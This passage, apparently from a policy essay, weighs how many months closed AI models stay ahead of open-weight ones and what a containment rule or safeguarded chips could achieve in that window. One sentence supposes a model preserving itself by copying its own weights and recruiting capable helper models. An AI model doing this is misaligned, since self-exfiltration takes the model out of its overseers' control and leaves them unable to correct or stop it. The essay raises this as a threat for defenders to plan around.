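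These figures depend on the choice of test. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using a fixed set of benchmarks to compare models over several years, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. An old test can make the gap look small because every recent model does well on it. An open-weight model can also match a closed one on a benchmark and still be worse at long, messy tasks that the benchmark doesn't cover.

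The gap could also be longer than the table suggests, because the table measures it from when outsiders can test a closed model. If a developer used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model caught up four months after the release, the advantage would have lasted seven months. A leak might be most dangerous in those first three months, when nobody outside the company has anything comparable. Better defences against distillation might lengthen the gap further, if open-weight developers rely on closed models' answers.

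For any particular model, then, the rule would provide a delay of roughly three to nine months. After that, it would do little to stop the model from obtaining capable helpers, though it could still stop the model from preserving itself by copying its own weights.

Whether a few months are enough depends on what defenders do in that time. A closed model that is good at finding security flaws can help companies fix them before an equally good open-weight model arrives. If most of the fixes are installed by then, the delay will have prevented damage. But TV boxes running years-old software that nobody updates will be just as vulnerable after the delay.

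The hardware will take much longer than that to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that enough chips with built-in safeguards could be in use between late 2031 and 2034. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind, models as strong as today's best will have been downloadable for at least four years by then, so the chips could protect only models that nobody has trained yet.
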